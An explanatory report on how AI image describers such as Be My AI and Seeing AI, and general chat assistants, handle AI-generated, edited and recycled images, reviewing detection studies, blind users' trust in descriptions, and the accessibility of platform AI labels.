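# How AI image describers and chat assistants handle synthetic, edited and recycled images

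## What the tools do with an image, and how an image can mislead

Image-describing software describes pictures in words and comes in two main forms. Assistive describers, such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, are apps or features built to tell blind and low-vision people what an image or a scene shows. General chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Copilot, are chatbots for the general public that accept images as well as text. People also ask these chatbots whether a picture they found online is real.

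Both kinds of tool now receive pictures that are AI-generated or doctored, or that show something other than what the caption claims. The tool may add a warning unprompted, answer a direct question rightly or wrongly, or describe an invented scene as though it had happened. The evidence on how often each occurs is uneven. Researchers and journalists have asked general chat assistants direct questions about such pictures several times, but nobody seems to have systematically tested what assistive describers do with fakes when the user asks only for a description.

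Blind people who wanted a picture described used to depend mostly on other people. Aira connects callers with trained interpreters, and Be My Eyes, the service behind Be My AI, began with sighted volunteers. Early versions of Seeing AI automated some of this with a mix of older computer-vision techniques. ChatGPT, Gemini and Be My AI now all run on vision-language models, according to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a paper on product captions for blind users. So image describers and chat assistants differ more in audience and interface than in the underlying technology.

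The tools' audiences also overlap. For *More Than Just Access* (2026), Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people who used Be My AI or Seeing AI. Between them, the participants had also used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They used the tools to read documents, identify objects and describe images, and generally could not check the answers themselves. One participant caught a wrong measurement only through prior knowledge of the subject.

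In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied daily use by giving 20 blind and low-vision people an app that followed the same steps as Seeing AI and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The user takes a photo, hears a one-sentence description, and can then ask questions in a chat. Each participant kept a diary for two weeks in late 2024. They made 551 entries in total, and in 68% of them they asked follow-up questions. They wanted to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens.

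In most of these cases authenticity is not an issue, because the user is pointing a camera at a real object, such as a pill bottle. It matters when the picture comes from somebody else, through a news feed or a message. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which long-term users of Be My AI said they also used it on social media.

### From pixels to a sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives the textbook account of a vision-language model, which has three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

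1. The system shrinks the picture if it is too large and cuts it into small squares, or patches. Claude's are 28 pixels on a side, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers; OpenAI gives 32 for its recent models. A picture of 1000 × 1000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 patches in Claude.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates every vector in the light of the others, so that a patch of plain grey can come to represent part of a road or part of an elephant. The results are "visual tokens".
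3. A connecting network converts the visual tokens into a form the language model can take in. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model, this is a small network trained on paired images and text, according to *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026).
4. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the user's request and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the request and the tokens already written.

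Write v for the visual tokens, q for the request and t₁ … tₙ for the answer. The model then assigns the answer the probability

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, q).

Nothing in this calculation represents the event itself, or whether a camera recorded it. The model may have knowledge from its training data that suggests a scene is implausible, and that can affect the wording. But a convincing picture of a bridge collapse produces the description "a collapsed bridge" whether or not a bridge fell.

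The usual way of scoring descriptions has the same gap. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave a description 3 out of 3 if it contained no hallucination, which they defined as information without matching visual evidence. An accurate description of a fabricated photo would therefore also score 3, though the definition makes sense for photos that users take of their own kitchens. In the study, 91.8% of the opening descriptions scored 3, but 22% of the answers to follow-up questions contained hallucinations.

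The models' image encoders can learn something about fakery from their training data, which pairs images with captions. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some captions on the web identify the image as AI-generated. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information an encoder retains. They subtracted the vector for the phrase "a real image" from the vector for "an AI-generated image" and scored pictures by how far they lay in the resulting direction. With one recent encoder, a randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen real image 95.7% of the time, averaged over 24 test sets. With a version of CLIP, an older and widely used encoder, the figure was 55.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

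Xu and colleagues tested encoders, not chat assistants, and their result doesn't show that a language model uses such information when a user asks for a description. Still, a describer that gives no warning may already have a usable clue. That clue also reflects things other than AI generation. Real paintings, screenshots and 3D renders scored as more "AI-generated" than real photographs did, and just saving a photo in a different format shifted its score.

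### Synthetic, edited and recycled images

A synthetic image, such as a photo-like picture of a dented car that never existed, comes entirely from a generative model. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had six image generators produce 1,200 pictures of the sort people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food.

An edited image is a photograph whose content somebody has changed, by hand or with AI. Tan and colleagues mention press reports of customers who allegedly sent sellers photos altered with AI to show rotten or damaged goods, in order to get refunds. If a customer photographs a sound peach and has an AI tool add mould, the image shows a real peach with fake mould.

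A recycled image is an unaltered photo or clip that someone presents as showing a different event, place or date. Suppose someone posts a genuine 2019 photograph of a flooded street as this morning's flood in another town. The caption is false, but the file is unchanged, so any test that examines only the pixels must return the same result for this post as for the original, and the correct result is that the image is unaltered. What the picture shows may still contradict the caption (a road sign in the wrong language, trees in full leaf in January), but a tool can't detect the contradiction if the user uploads the image without the caption.

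### Three routes to a verdict

An assistant can inspect the pixels for flaws, search the web for reports about the image, or read a provenance signal, meaning machine-readable evidence of where the file came from.

Pixel inspection needs only the image, so it is the only method available for a picture that nobody has published and no software has marked. Its accuracy varies enormously with the generator. Tan and colleagues showed 1,200 fakes and 200 real photographs to four models of the GPT-5.1 generation. On average, the models caught 97.6% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but 5.9% of those from the stronger Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They never called a real photograph synthetic in 800 decisions. They leaned heavily towards answering "real", which avoids false alarms but misses good fakes. Sighted people are not very reliable either, as 136 lay participants were right 64.8% of the time overall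 and did no better than chance on the two hardest generators.

Newer models do better on at least one task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models 198 face portraits, some real and some AI-made. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%, with real and fake images weighted equally, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also labelled 22.7% of the real portraits as AI-made. The test was narrow, however. The fakes came from generators of July 2025, and each model first saw four labelled examples, which an ordinary user would not provide. Swapping those examples for others, together with the models' own run-to-run noise, changed the answer at least once for about one image in four.

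Small edits are harder for this route than whole fakes. For *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. They consider AI edits made on a phone to otherwise real scenes the hardest type, because nearly everything in the frame is authentic. Gemini, the best of the seven general models they tested, caught 51.9% of the fakes.

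The two studies also got opposite results for Claude Opus 4.8. In the test by Kim and colleagues, it identified only 31.8% of the real portraits correctly, because it called almost everything AI. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, it identified all 21 real photographs correctly but missed about two thirds of the fakes. The images and prompts both differed, so it is unclear which was responsible, but a model's tendency to call images real or fake is evidently not fixed enough for a user to learn and correct for. Anthropic's own guide advises against relying on Claude to detect fake images.

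Web search can expose a misleading image that has no visible flaw. It is well suited to recycled images, because an earlier, dated copy of the flood photo proves that the photo is older than claimed. It can also find a fact-checker's article on a viral fake. It helps little with a picture that is minutes old or was shared only in a family chat group, and it repeats any errors in the pages it finds. An assistant can also miss an existing match, particularly if it searches with its own written description of the picture instead of the picture itself.

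Provenance signals come in two main types. Content Credentials, an open standard also known as C2PA, are signed metadata that record how a file was made and edited. SynthID is Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which a matching detector reads from the pixels. A valid signal can identify a fake that looks perfect. However, Deshmukh and colleagues note that these schemes depend on voluntary adoption and give no protection against the mass of unmarked content already in circulation. A missing signal therefore proves very little. An AI watermark is irrelevant to recycled images, but a credential written by the camera could expose a false date if it were still attached.

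Anthropic's guide states that Claude does not receive an image's metadata, and OpenAI's documentation states that its models do not process metadata or file names. A file could therefore carry a signed declaration that AI made it, and the model would not receive that declaration. Reading it takes a separate check that the company builds around the model.

### What the user asks, and what can come back

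The cases involve three requests. A user who says "Describe this" is not asking whether the image is authentic, so the assistant has to volunteer any authenticity caveat (a statement that the image may be synthetic, edited or recycled, or that the assistant cannot tell). The product's hidden instructions may leave little room for one. For instance, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to limit the first description to one sentence.

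"Is this real?" and "is this AI-generated?" sound interchangeable, and for a synthetic image they are. For the other kinds the right answers come apart:

| The picture | "Is this real?" | "Is this AI-generated?" |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | No | Yes |
| Edited by hand | Not in the altered part | No |
| Edited with AI | Not in the altered part | In part |
| Recycled | The photograph is, the story attached to it isn't | No |
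| Genuine and honestly presented | Yes | No |

Recycled images are especially misleading because an assistant can truthfully say that an old flood photo is not AI-generated, and the user can still come away believing that the flood happened this morning.

A correct verdict is one that matches the facts. False reassurance means telling the user that a synthetic, edited or recycled image is what it is presented as. A false alarm means telling the user that a genuine photograph is AI-generated or fake. Calling the flood photo AI-generated counts as a false alarm because the reason is wrong, even though the suspicion is justified. Describing a fabricated scene without a caveat is not quite false reassurance, since the user didn't ask for a verdict, but they may well take the description as one.

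Real photographs called fake and fake images called real should be counted separately. In the collection that Deshmukh and colleagues assembled, a program that always answered "fake" would be right 79% of the time. One of the seven general models they tested, GLM-5.2, called every real photograph fake.

In the two remaining outcomes, the user gets no verdict. In a refusal, the assistant declines to consider the question, much as Claude, under Anthropic's rules, declines to name people in pictures. In an admission that it cannot tell, the assistant considers the question and reports that the evidence doesn't settle it. That will often be the best answer when the assistant has only the pixels to go on, but it is rare. Tan and colleagues offered their four models an "unsure" option, and the models chose it in 9 of 5,600 responses (about 0.2%), while the human participants chose it 5.4% of the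 time. For all four models, higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy, which is a problem for a listener who has only the wording to go by. Dey and colleagues also warn that these tools can state an error as confidently as a correct answer.

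## Be My AI and Seeing AI when asked only to describe

A limited search found no test of how often Be My AI or Seeing AI warns users, unprompted, that a picture is fake, and no dated user report of either app pointing out an AI-made picture or failing to. The available evidence comes from the companies' help pages and warnings, and from interviews with blind people about ordinary photos. It shows fairly clearly how the apps could describe a fake picture without warning the user, but not how often this happens.

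### From photo to description

Be My Eyes developed Be My AI with OpenAI in 2023. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model behind the app, *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the pilot began with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and grew to 16,000 by September, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. The app still uses an OpenAI model, but it is unclear which one. The Be My Eyes help page *Be My AI Image to text assistance*, online in July 2026, mentions only OpenAI's GPT language model, without a version number.

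The user takes a photo, and the app describes it without waiting for a question. The user can then tap "Ask more" to type questions or add more pictures, and call a sighted volunteer from there.

The app also accepts pictures that the user didn't take. *Using Be My AI*, Be My Eyes' list of common questions about the app, explains that users can send it a picture from Facebook or a web browser by pressing and holding the picture and choosing "Describe with Be My Eyes" from a menu. Most fakes would presumably reach the app this way. As the page describes it, the user shares the picture but not the post around it, so the app wouldn't receive a false caption, which is the only thing wrong with a recycled image.

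Any "AI-generated" label the platform displays next to the picture would stay behind too. Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) warn that people may often miss such labels, especially purely visual ones.

Seeing AI describes an image in two steps. Nason (2023), in *Seeing AI has got more AI*, described the change on AppleVis, a community site for blind users of Apple devices, when it arrived in October 2023. The app first gave the same short description as before, almost instantly, and users had to select "More Info" for a detailed one. According to the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), that button sent the picture to GPT-4. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android* describes the same two steps for Android phones. Users couldn't ask follow-up questions at first, but release notes for Microsoft's *Seeing AI* in Apple's app store list them as a later addition. The app can also describe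 a video scene by scene, which Be My AI cannot.

This means that, at least in the 2023 version, a user who stopped at the short description never got an answer from GPT-4, the larger model, and so missed anything it might have detected in the picture.

### What the companies tell users

Be My Eyes tells users on its help page not to use Be My AI to scan medicines or read dosages. Its *Terms & Conditions* (2023) add that the AI may describe things that aren't in the image, and advise users to have a human check the result if they have any doubt about something important.

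That warning is about hallucination, but a description of a fake can mislead even if nothing in it is hallucinated. Neither help page mentions AI-made or edited pictures, or any check for provenance signals. The terms do include a general disclaimer about the reliability of content users submit. It would technically cover a fake, but it is boilerplate that protects the company, and few users will take it as advice.

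OpenAI addressed the problem in the GPT-4V system card. Some of the outside experts OpenAI had asked to look for weaknesses in the model tested whether it could spot disinformation in an image. The model performed inconsistently, and OpenAI suggested that its performance might depend on how well known and recent the false story was. The card concludes that OpenAI had not trained GPT-4V for this purpose and that the model "should not be used as a way to detect disinformation" or to verify whether something is true.

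OpenAI's warning about truth and falsehood is clear, but it appears in the card's section on disinformation risks. The section on Be My Eyes lists what that company tells blind users not to do: rely on the app for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street, or give up the cane or the guide dog. Neither that list nor the help pages include the warning, so the people most likely to need it would have had to find it in a technical report.

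The warning is also three years old and covers one model. When asked directly, newer OpenAI models do much better on some kinds of fake, as the portrait test by Kim and colleagues showed, and much worse on others. Be My Eyes doesn't name the version it uses, so users can't tell which of these results apply to the app.

OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, a promotional customer story from the time of the pilot, claims that the tool can match a human volunteer's level of context and understanding. Matching a volunteer would not make it reliable at spotting fakes, since the lay participants tested by Tan and colleagues were often wrong. Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI'* recommends the volunteers to anyone who wants to check a result, and a volunteer can at least ask where the picture came from. Checking a picture stored on the user's phone may be difficult, though. According to the terms, volunteers see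 live video from the user's camera, and the help page doesn't explain how they would view a picture stored on the same phone.

Less information is available about Microsoft's Seeing AI. Microsoft's *How to tell if images are AI-generated* (2024) offers consumers general advice but does not cover what Seeing AI will mention. The user studies below all concern Be My AI, and their findings may not apply to Seeing AI.

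The silence is also hard to interpret because what Be My AI leaves out can reflect a decision by its supplier, OpenAI. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes told its testers that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes shared its users' frustration and was working with OpenAI on a long-term solution. If the app describes a fake without a caveat, the model may have detected nothing, OpenAI may have trained it to avoid such comments, or the instructions that Be My Eyes sends with each picture may discourage them. The help pages don't publish those instructions, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

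### The description comes before the question

Paasch (2025), in *Når generativ AI fejler* ("When generative AI fails"), describes the way Be My AI works as "image first – intention after". The user can't say what they want to know until the first description has arrived, so any warning in that description has to come unprompted.

In a Danish master's thesis about six blind users of the app, Paasch argues that this order can end up excluding users, a paradoxical result for an assistive tool. The six had worked around it by composing their photos to signal what they wanted and by developing techniques for wording their prompts.

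Six people are too few to show how common these experiences are, and a master's thesis does not go through journal peer review. Paasch was also studying how users cope with information they can't check, rather than how the app handles fakes. But this section doesn't need to rely heavily on the thesis, because the order is not in dispute. Be My Eyes' own help pages describe it, and a larger study found the same difficulty.

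For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 Be My AI users and collected 50 of the app's descriptions, 22 from participants and 28 from social media and blogs. One participant complained that the app "loves to make general descriptions" and doesn't know what to focus on. In an example from X, a user sent the app a photo of eggs in a frying pan. The app reported three eggs and a broken yolk mixing with the white, but did not mention any shell. When the user asked whether there were shells in her eggs, the app replied that there was a small piece near the bottom left of the broken yolk.

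The same could happen with a fake picture. The model may be able to detect something odd, and may answer correctly if asked directly, yet leave it out of a general description because nothing in the request made it relevant. A cook knows to worry about eggshell, but someone who hears a fluent description of a flooded street has no particular reason to ask whether the picture is real.

Eggshell is visible, but a good synthetic image may have no visible flaw, in which case a follow-up question won't help much. Follow-up answers were also less reliable than first descriptions in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues.

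Users also can't apply half of the workaround that Paasch describes to this kind of picture. They can recompose a photo of their own kitchen, but not one that a stranger posted on Facebook. They can only change the prompt, which means they have to think of the question to ask.

Xie and colleagues propose that future apps should predict a user's questions from their earlier ones and, with consent, from data such as time and location. If a user had asked about shells before, the app could check for shells in any image of eggs. It could presumably also add a caveat by default for users who often ask whether pictures are real. This would not help users who have never thought to ask, which is the harder case.

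### What Be My AI mentions unprompted

Be My AI comments on more than the contents of a scene. Participants told Xie and colleagues that it would alert them when a photo was blurry or cut off, which is a remark about the picture itself, much as an authenticity caveat would be. The app also tends to end with a sentence about mood, such as a "serene and peaceful atmosphere", which is a judgement and sometimes a questionable one. So it would be odd to exclude authenticity caveats on the grounds that a description should stick to visible objects.

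In *An interesting difference between Access AI and Be My Eyes*, a July 2024 post on the AppleVis forum, a member posting as Assistive Intelligence (2024) described sending the same picture from Mastodon to Be My AI and Aira's Access AI. The picture was a set of four film stills with joke captions about AI. Both apps called it a meme in their first descriptions, without being asked what kind of image it was. Be My AI also named the film, *Attack of the Clones*, in its first description, while Access AI named it only after the user asked for more.

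This is an anecdote about one picture, and the picture wasn't AI-made. It suggests that the apps will identify an altered image when its format makes the alteration obvious, which isn't the case with a photorealistic fake. The two apps also differed, in that Access AI evidently could identify the film but left it out at first.

Be My AI can also state a guess as a fact. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people and sent them a stock photograph of a man walking a dog. The app described a man with a guide dog that appeared to be a Rottweiler, and it put the cane and the leash in the wrong hands. The dog wore no harness, so nothing in the photo showed that it was a guide dog. When one participant asked whether the app was sure about the breed, it answered confidently. He then told it to prove that this was a guide dog, and it replied that it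 had assumed so because of the white cane.

The app added a plausible story to its description, and its output identified this as an assumption only when questioned. The photo was genuine, so the example isn't evidence about how the app handles fakes. However, treating a photo-like picture as a record of a real event is a similar assumption, and a much easier one to make.

Users were not well placed to catch it. Three participants doubted the Rottweiler because they knew that guide dogs are rarely of that breed, but such knowledge won't help anyone spot a plausible fake. Even participants who were sceptical about generative AI in general tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions, partly because they seemed detailed enough. When a description was wrong, participants first blamed the quality of the photo. Some trust in the app is understandable, given that 53.9% of users' comments about it in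 an AFB survey of AI use were enthusiastically positive.

There is some evidence that blind users want to hear about authenticity. *From Provenance to Aberrations* (Das, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2024) examined what screen reader users want from alt text (the written description attached to an online image, which a screen reader speaks aloud) when the image is AI-generated. According to Adnin and Das's summary of the findings, users wanted to know where the image came from and whether it contained anything unrealistic. The second request is hard for an automatic describer to meet, because a model that describes a hand with six fingers as "a woman waving" leaves out the flaw that might have alerted a sighted viewer.

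*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) argues that description systems for blind people must communicate their own limitations as well as describe accurately. But one participant interviewed by Xie and colleagues wanted less editorialising and "only" the facts. That complaint was about an app calling a cat happy, so it probably shouldn't count against a short, well-founded caveat, though it would count against attaching "this may be AI-generated" to every picture. Users would soon learn to ignore such a routine warning anyway.

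An omission can also mislead people other than the one who received the description. Be My Eyes' launch announcement suggests using the app's descriptions on social media, and two participants in Adnin and Das's study pasted them into ChatGPT to produce posts or stories. If the first description presents a fabricated scene as real, the next reader gets the same claim without the picture to examine.

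### What a proper test would need

The same gap exists for general chat assistants, since the published tests mostly ask them directly whether a picture is real, though people often want only a description from these tools too. In OpenAI's sample of early developers' GPT-4V prompts from July and August 2023, 20% were requests for a general explanation or description of an image.

A useful test would give each assistant matched pairs of real and fake pictures, for example a genuine photo of a flooded street and a synthetic one with similar content. It would use a neutral request and a direct question, in separate conversations so that one couldn't influence the other. The four combinations measure different things:

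| | Fake picture | Matching real picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe this" | Volunteered caveats | Unnecessary caveats |
| "Is this real?" | Fakes caught | False alarms |

The real pictures are essential because without them, an app that hedged about everything would get a perfect score. Comparing the two rows for fakes would also help locate the problem. Better instructions might be enough to fix an assistant that catches most fakes when asked but rarely mentions them in a description, but they won't fix one that misses them either way.

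Be My AI describes any picture it receives, so the neutral condition needs no prompt. Testers would have to use the app itself, since sending the pictures directly to an OpenAI model would bypass Be My Eyes' instructions. They would also need to record the date, because the model behind the app can change without notice. They should test each recycled image with and without its false caption.

Each picture needs several runs because the same model can answer differently each time, but repeats can't replace a large set of pictures. If an app gave no caveat on 100 different fakes, the true rate at which it gives caveats on fakes of that kind could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten runs on each of ten fakes would also produce 100 descriptions, but they would be much weaker evidence of how the app handles other fakes.

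## An AI-generated influencer in Instagram's image descriptions

Researchers have documented at least one synthetic picture on Instagram, outside any assistive app, that was described fluently to a blind or low-vision user in a description that didn't mention whether it was authentic. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 blind or low-vision people and 15 sighted people in the US about AI-generated media and watched them go through real posts.

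Each interview took about an hour over Zoom. After some general questions, participants shared their screens and opened AI-generated items from a set of 12 the researchers had picked: three on YouTube, four on TikTok and five on Instagram. Eight were videos, two were audio and only two were still pictures. One picture showed the actor Will Smith dressed as a Muslim. The other, from the account of Aitana Lopez, showed her on a supposed visit to New York. Lopez is a "virtual influencer", an invented character with a social media account and photo-like pictures of her life.

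### The woman in the subway station

One participant, a woman with some light perception, found that the Lopez post had an image description. As she relayed it, the description was "an influencer model stands confidently against a black pillar in an urban subway station", with no mention of AI. She brought the description up as a good thing about Facebook and Instagram.

She wondered aloud whether Instagram or AI had written the description. Ide and colleagues call it automatically generated in the caption to a screenshot. If that is right, an automatic describer described a synthetic picture without a caveat. If the people behind the account wrote it, they knew that the picture was synthetic and didn't say so.

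The sentence describes the picture accurately but suggests that a real woman stood in a real station. As with Be My AI's first description, nobody had asked whether the picture was real.

In their notes on why they chose each item, Ide and colleagues rated this one difficult for sighted people, because the picture looks highly realistic, and for blind people, because nothing in the description gives them a reason to suspect AI. They expected the Will Smith picture to be easier, since a blind user could probably tell from the description that the scene was fictional. So a plain description can make a listener suspicious if the scene is absurd enough, but this one is just a woman standing in a subway station.

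Instagram had a label for such posts. In the mobile app, the words "AI info" alternated in the post's header with the location of the fictional trip. The Lopez post was the only Instagram item in the set with a platform label, and two sighted participants apparently had it in mind when they complained about the alternation. One of them explained that people who glance up and see "New York" will think they have already read that line and won't look again.

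This example is one participant's account of the description of one post. It can't show how often Instagram's descriptions leave out that an image is AI-generated, or whether they still do.

### Who noticed the labels

The researchers also counted how many participants used each kind of sign before anyone prompted them to look for it. "Post description" here means the text a creator writes to accompany a post, not the image description.

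| Sign that the item was AI-made | Blind or low-vision (of 13) | Sighted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 4 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Post description | 3 | 8 |
| Comments | 1 | 6 |
| Visible watermark | 0 | 8 |
| Single-line AI label | 0 | 5 |
| AI notice hidden behind a "more" button | 1 | 1 |
| Label alternating with the location | 0 | 1 |

The watermark result is the least surprising, because blind participants' screen readers could not read words that were part of the picture. The watermarks were visible marks, such as the name of the AI tool in small white letters. Screen readers also could not read the larger text that some creators had laid over their videos, such as "AI commercial". Sighted participants found this text hard to miss, while blind participants were generally unaware of it.

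The single-line label is more worrying because a screen reader can in principle read it. One blind participant blamed the page's lack of proper headings, which made him step through it item by item, and he heard no label. Another pointed out that using a screen reader during a video means listening to two voices at once. Only one blind participant reached YouTube's notice, which she found by pressing "more". Its wording ("Altered or synthetic content") made her think somebody had edited the clip, not that AI had generated it.

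Blind participants did about as well as sighted ones with titles and hashtags. One said her screen reader announces a YouTube video's title as soon as the window opens, so she can tell immediately. This suggests that much of the gap comes from where platforms put the sign and how they code it, both of which they could change.

The groups are small, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If both groups were equally likely to notice watermarks, Fisher's exact test gives about a 1 in 400 chance of a split at least as lopsided as 0 of 13 against 8 of 15. For the single-line label, the chance is about 1 in 23, which is much weaker evidence, especially since it is one of eight comparisons.

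The other limits mostly concern the set-up. The counts pool all the items, and not every item carried every sign. Most participants used laptops, but the alternating label existed only in Instagram's mobile app, so its counts of 0 and 1 mean very little. All the items carried some sign that they were AI-made, which pictures meant to deceive often lack, and the participants knew the interview was about AI-generated content. Both facts probably made the two groups look more alert than they would be while scrolling at home.

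In *I Don't Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth*, Sharevski and Zeidieh (2025) reached a similar conclusion about TikTok's misinformation warnings, a broader category than AI labels. They interviewed 13 low-vision or blind users of the app and found that the warnings were inaccessible in 93% of cases.

### Should alt text carry the warning?

Participants in the study by Ide and colleagues disagreed about whether to put the warning in the alt text, where blind users who miss the labels could still hear it.

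One of them, a totally blind woman who described herself as a digital accessibility specialist, was against it. In her view, alt text exists to describe what is visible, and she didn't trust automatic alt text. Facebook had once described a photo of a puppy in her lap as a child and a cat. Another blind participant was in favour. He had noticed that Facebook and Microsoft Word add a note saying when a description is automatic, and he suggested a similar note for AI-generated images.

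Those two notes would sound almost identical. "AI-generated" at the end of a description could mean that software wrote the description or that software made the picture, and a listener who takes it the first way learns nothing from it about the picture. Das and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended wording that makes clear that the note refers to the image.

Their study is the best evidence on what screen reader users want from descriptions of AI-generated images. In spring 2023 they recruited 16 people who make AI images and 16 screen reader users. The screen reader users compared four versions of alt text for each image: the prompt that produced it and descriptions by its creator, accessibility experts and a captioning model. They then wrote their own ideal version. Twenty-seven of the images had a visible watermark naming the AI model, and the screen reader users mentioned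 the watermark in their ideal alt text for 23 of them. The creators mentioned it for only 5 in their original descriptions, and for 16 in the ideal descriptions they wrote after seeing the alternatives.

The figure of 23 probably overstates the demand somewhat, because participants could copy from the versions in front of them, and the experts' version always mentioned the watermark. A few didn't care about it, including one who called it unnecessary for the picture and another who said she probably wouldn't pay attention to it. Still, most wanted the information, and some cited misinformation as the reason. One recalled a very realistic AI image of Barack Obama and Angela Merkel dancing on a beach.

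Participants also wanted the AI disclosure in plain language. One heard a model's name at the end of a description of a robot and wondered whether it was the robot's name. Das and colleagues suggest a phrase such as "AI-generated image", with "possibly" in front if the describer is only inferring this from how the picture looks. Some listeners would find even that too much. One participant was happy to hear that the hands in a picture had no clearly recognisable fingers, but thought blaming an AI model for this was "just opinion".

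Das and colleagues would put the phrase at the end, where people can easily skip it. That makes sense for the images they used, such as a hamster with a bird's head, which the participants knew were AI-made. The beginning seems better for a realistic picture that people might think is real. Most of the blind participants interviewed by Ide and colleagues wanted to hear about AI before the content, though they were mainly talking about video.

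The accessibility specialist's objection is partly right. One screen reader user told Das and colleagues that alt text should contain whatever is in the image, including a watermark or an obvious AI look. On that principle alone, the alt text for the Lopez picture could leave out that it was AI-generated, because sighted people can't see that in the picture either. They learn it from the label, which blind users are missing, so the most direct remedy is a label that screen readers announce reliably. Ide and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a standard machine-readable record, modelled on Content Credentials, that assistive tools could read wherever the platform chose to display it.

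Her other worry, that automatic descriptions are unreliable, matters less in this case than it seems to, because the post already had an AI label and Instagram only needed to copy the label's text into the description. An unlabelled fake is harder. The describer would have to detect the fabrication itself, and software that confuses a puppy with a cat shouldn't be trusted to judge from the image alone whether a photo is real.

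### What listeners make of a plain description

Das and colleagues note that web accessibility guidelines advise against stating an image's style in alt text, on the assumption that the image is a photograph. A listener who hears about a woman in a subway station, with no mention of a painting or a render, is therefore following convention in picturing a photo.

Listeners also tend to defend a description against evidence that it is wrong. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), well before the current models existed, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues observed six blind or visually impaired people using automatic captions. The participants trusted the captions a great deal, and when a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they made up details to reconcile the two.

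MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people to see whether a caption's wording could change this. People were more likely to conclude that an ill-fitting caption was mistaken when it stressed the chance of being wrong, and more likely to suppose that some detail was missing when it stressed the chance of being right. The emphasis made this difference even though both framings can express the same probability (a 20% chance of error is an 80% chance of being correct).

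Captions in 2017 were cruder than today's, so the exact results may not carry over, but the tendency to fill gaps probably does. One participant in the 2023 interviews for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) worried that people would believe Be My AI more readily because it sounds human.

However, a warning about errors in the description would not have helped with the Lopez picture. A listener told of a 20% chance of a mistake might have wondered whether the pillar was black. Descriptions need separate wording to convey doubt about whether the scene ever took place.

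### How blind users check, and where it fails

*Misfitting With AI* is the most detailed account of how blind people check what these tools tell them. It draws on interviews with 26 people, all but one of them totally blind. All 26 used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI.

Many of their checks relied on things they already knew. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Others used touch or hearing. An app suggested that one package was an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but its owner could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane. When Be My AI reported a vending machine in a school staff room, a teacher thought this unlikely and asked a colleague, who confirmed it. The same teacher called a phone extension that Be My AI had read out, to check it, and reached the school counsellor instead.

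All of these work because there is a real object or place to compare with the description. With a picture from a stranger's account, there is nothing to touch or call. A sighted friend can confirm that it shows a woman in a station, but may be no better able to tell that she doesn't exist. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* seem to have understood this problem in general terms. They avoided using AI for tasks where errors were likely and hard to verify, and one gave picture descriptions as an example.

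Asking the app follow-up questions doesn't provide an independent check either. Be My AI described one participant's white cane as a hiking pole, and repeated that answer when asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane. Another participant doubted that confidence ratings could ever work, because the software would be relying on its own measurements with no original to compare them against.

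People who check for mistakes catch only some of them, even when the mistakes are ordinary. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), participants found only half of an object recogniser's errors, and repeating the task didn't significantly increase that proportion.

Comparing several tools is a more promising method. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a system that automates it. The system sends the same question about an image to three models, three times each, and summarises where the nine answers agree, where they conflict and what appears in only one. In a test with 15 blind or low-vision people, participants were 4.9 times as good at identifying unreliable claims with this approach as with a single description. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing variations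 to a single description.

The method works because hallucinations tend to vary. If a model invents a number on a chart, another model, or the same one on a second try, will often produce a different number, so comparing the answers reveals the error. A synthetic picture doesn't cause this kind of disagreement. All nine answers would probably describe a woman in a subway station, which is accurately what the picture shows, and a user could easily take their agreement as confirmation that the scene was real.

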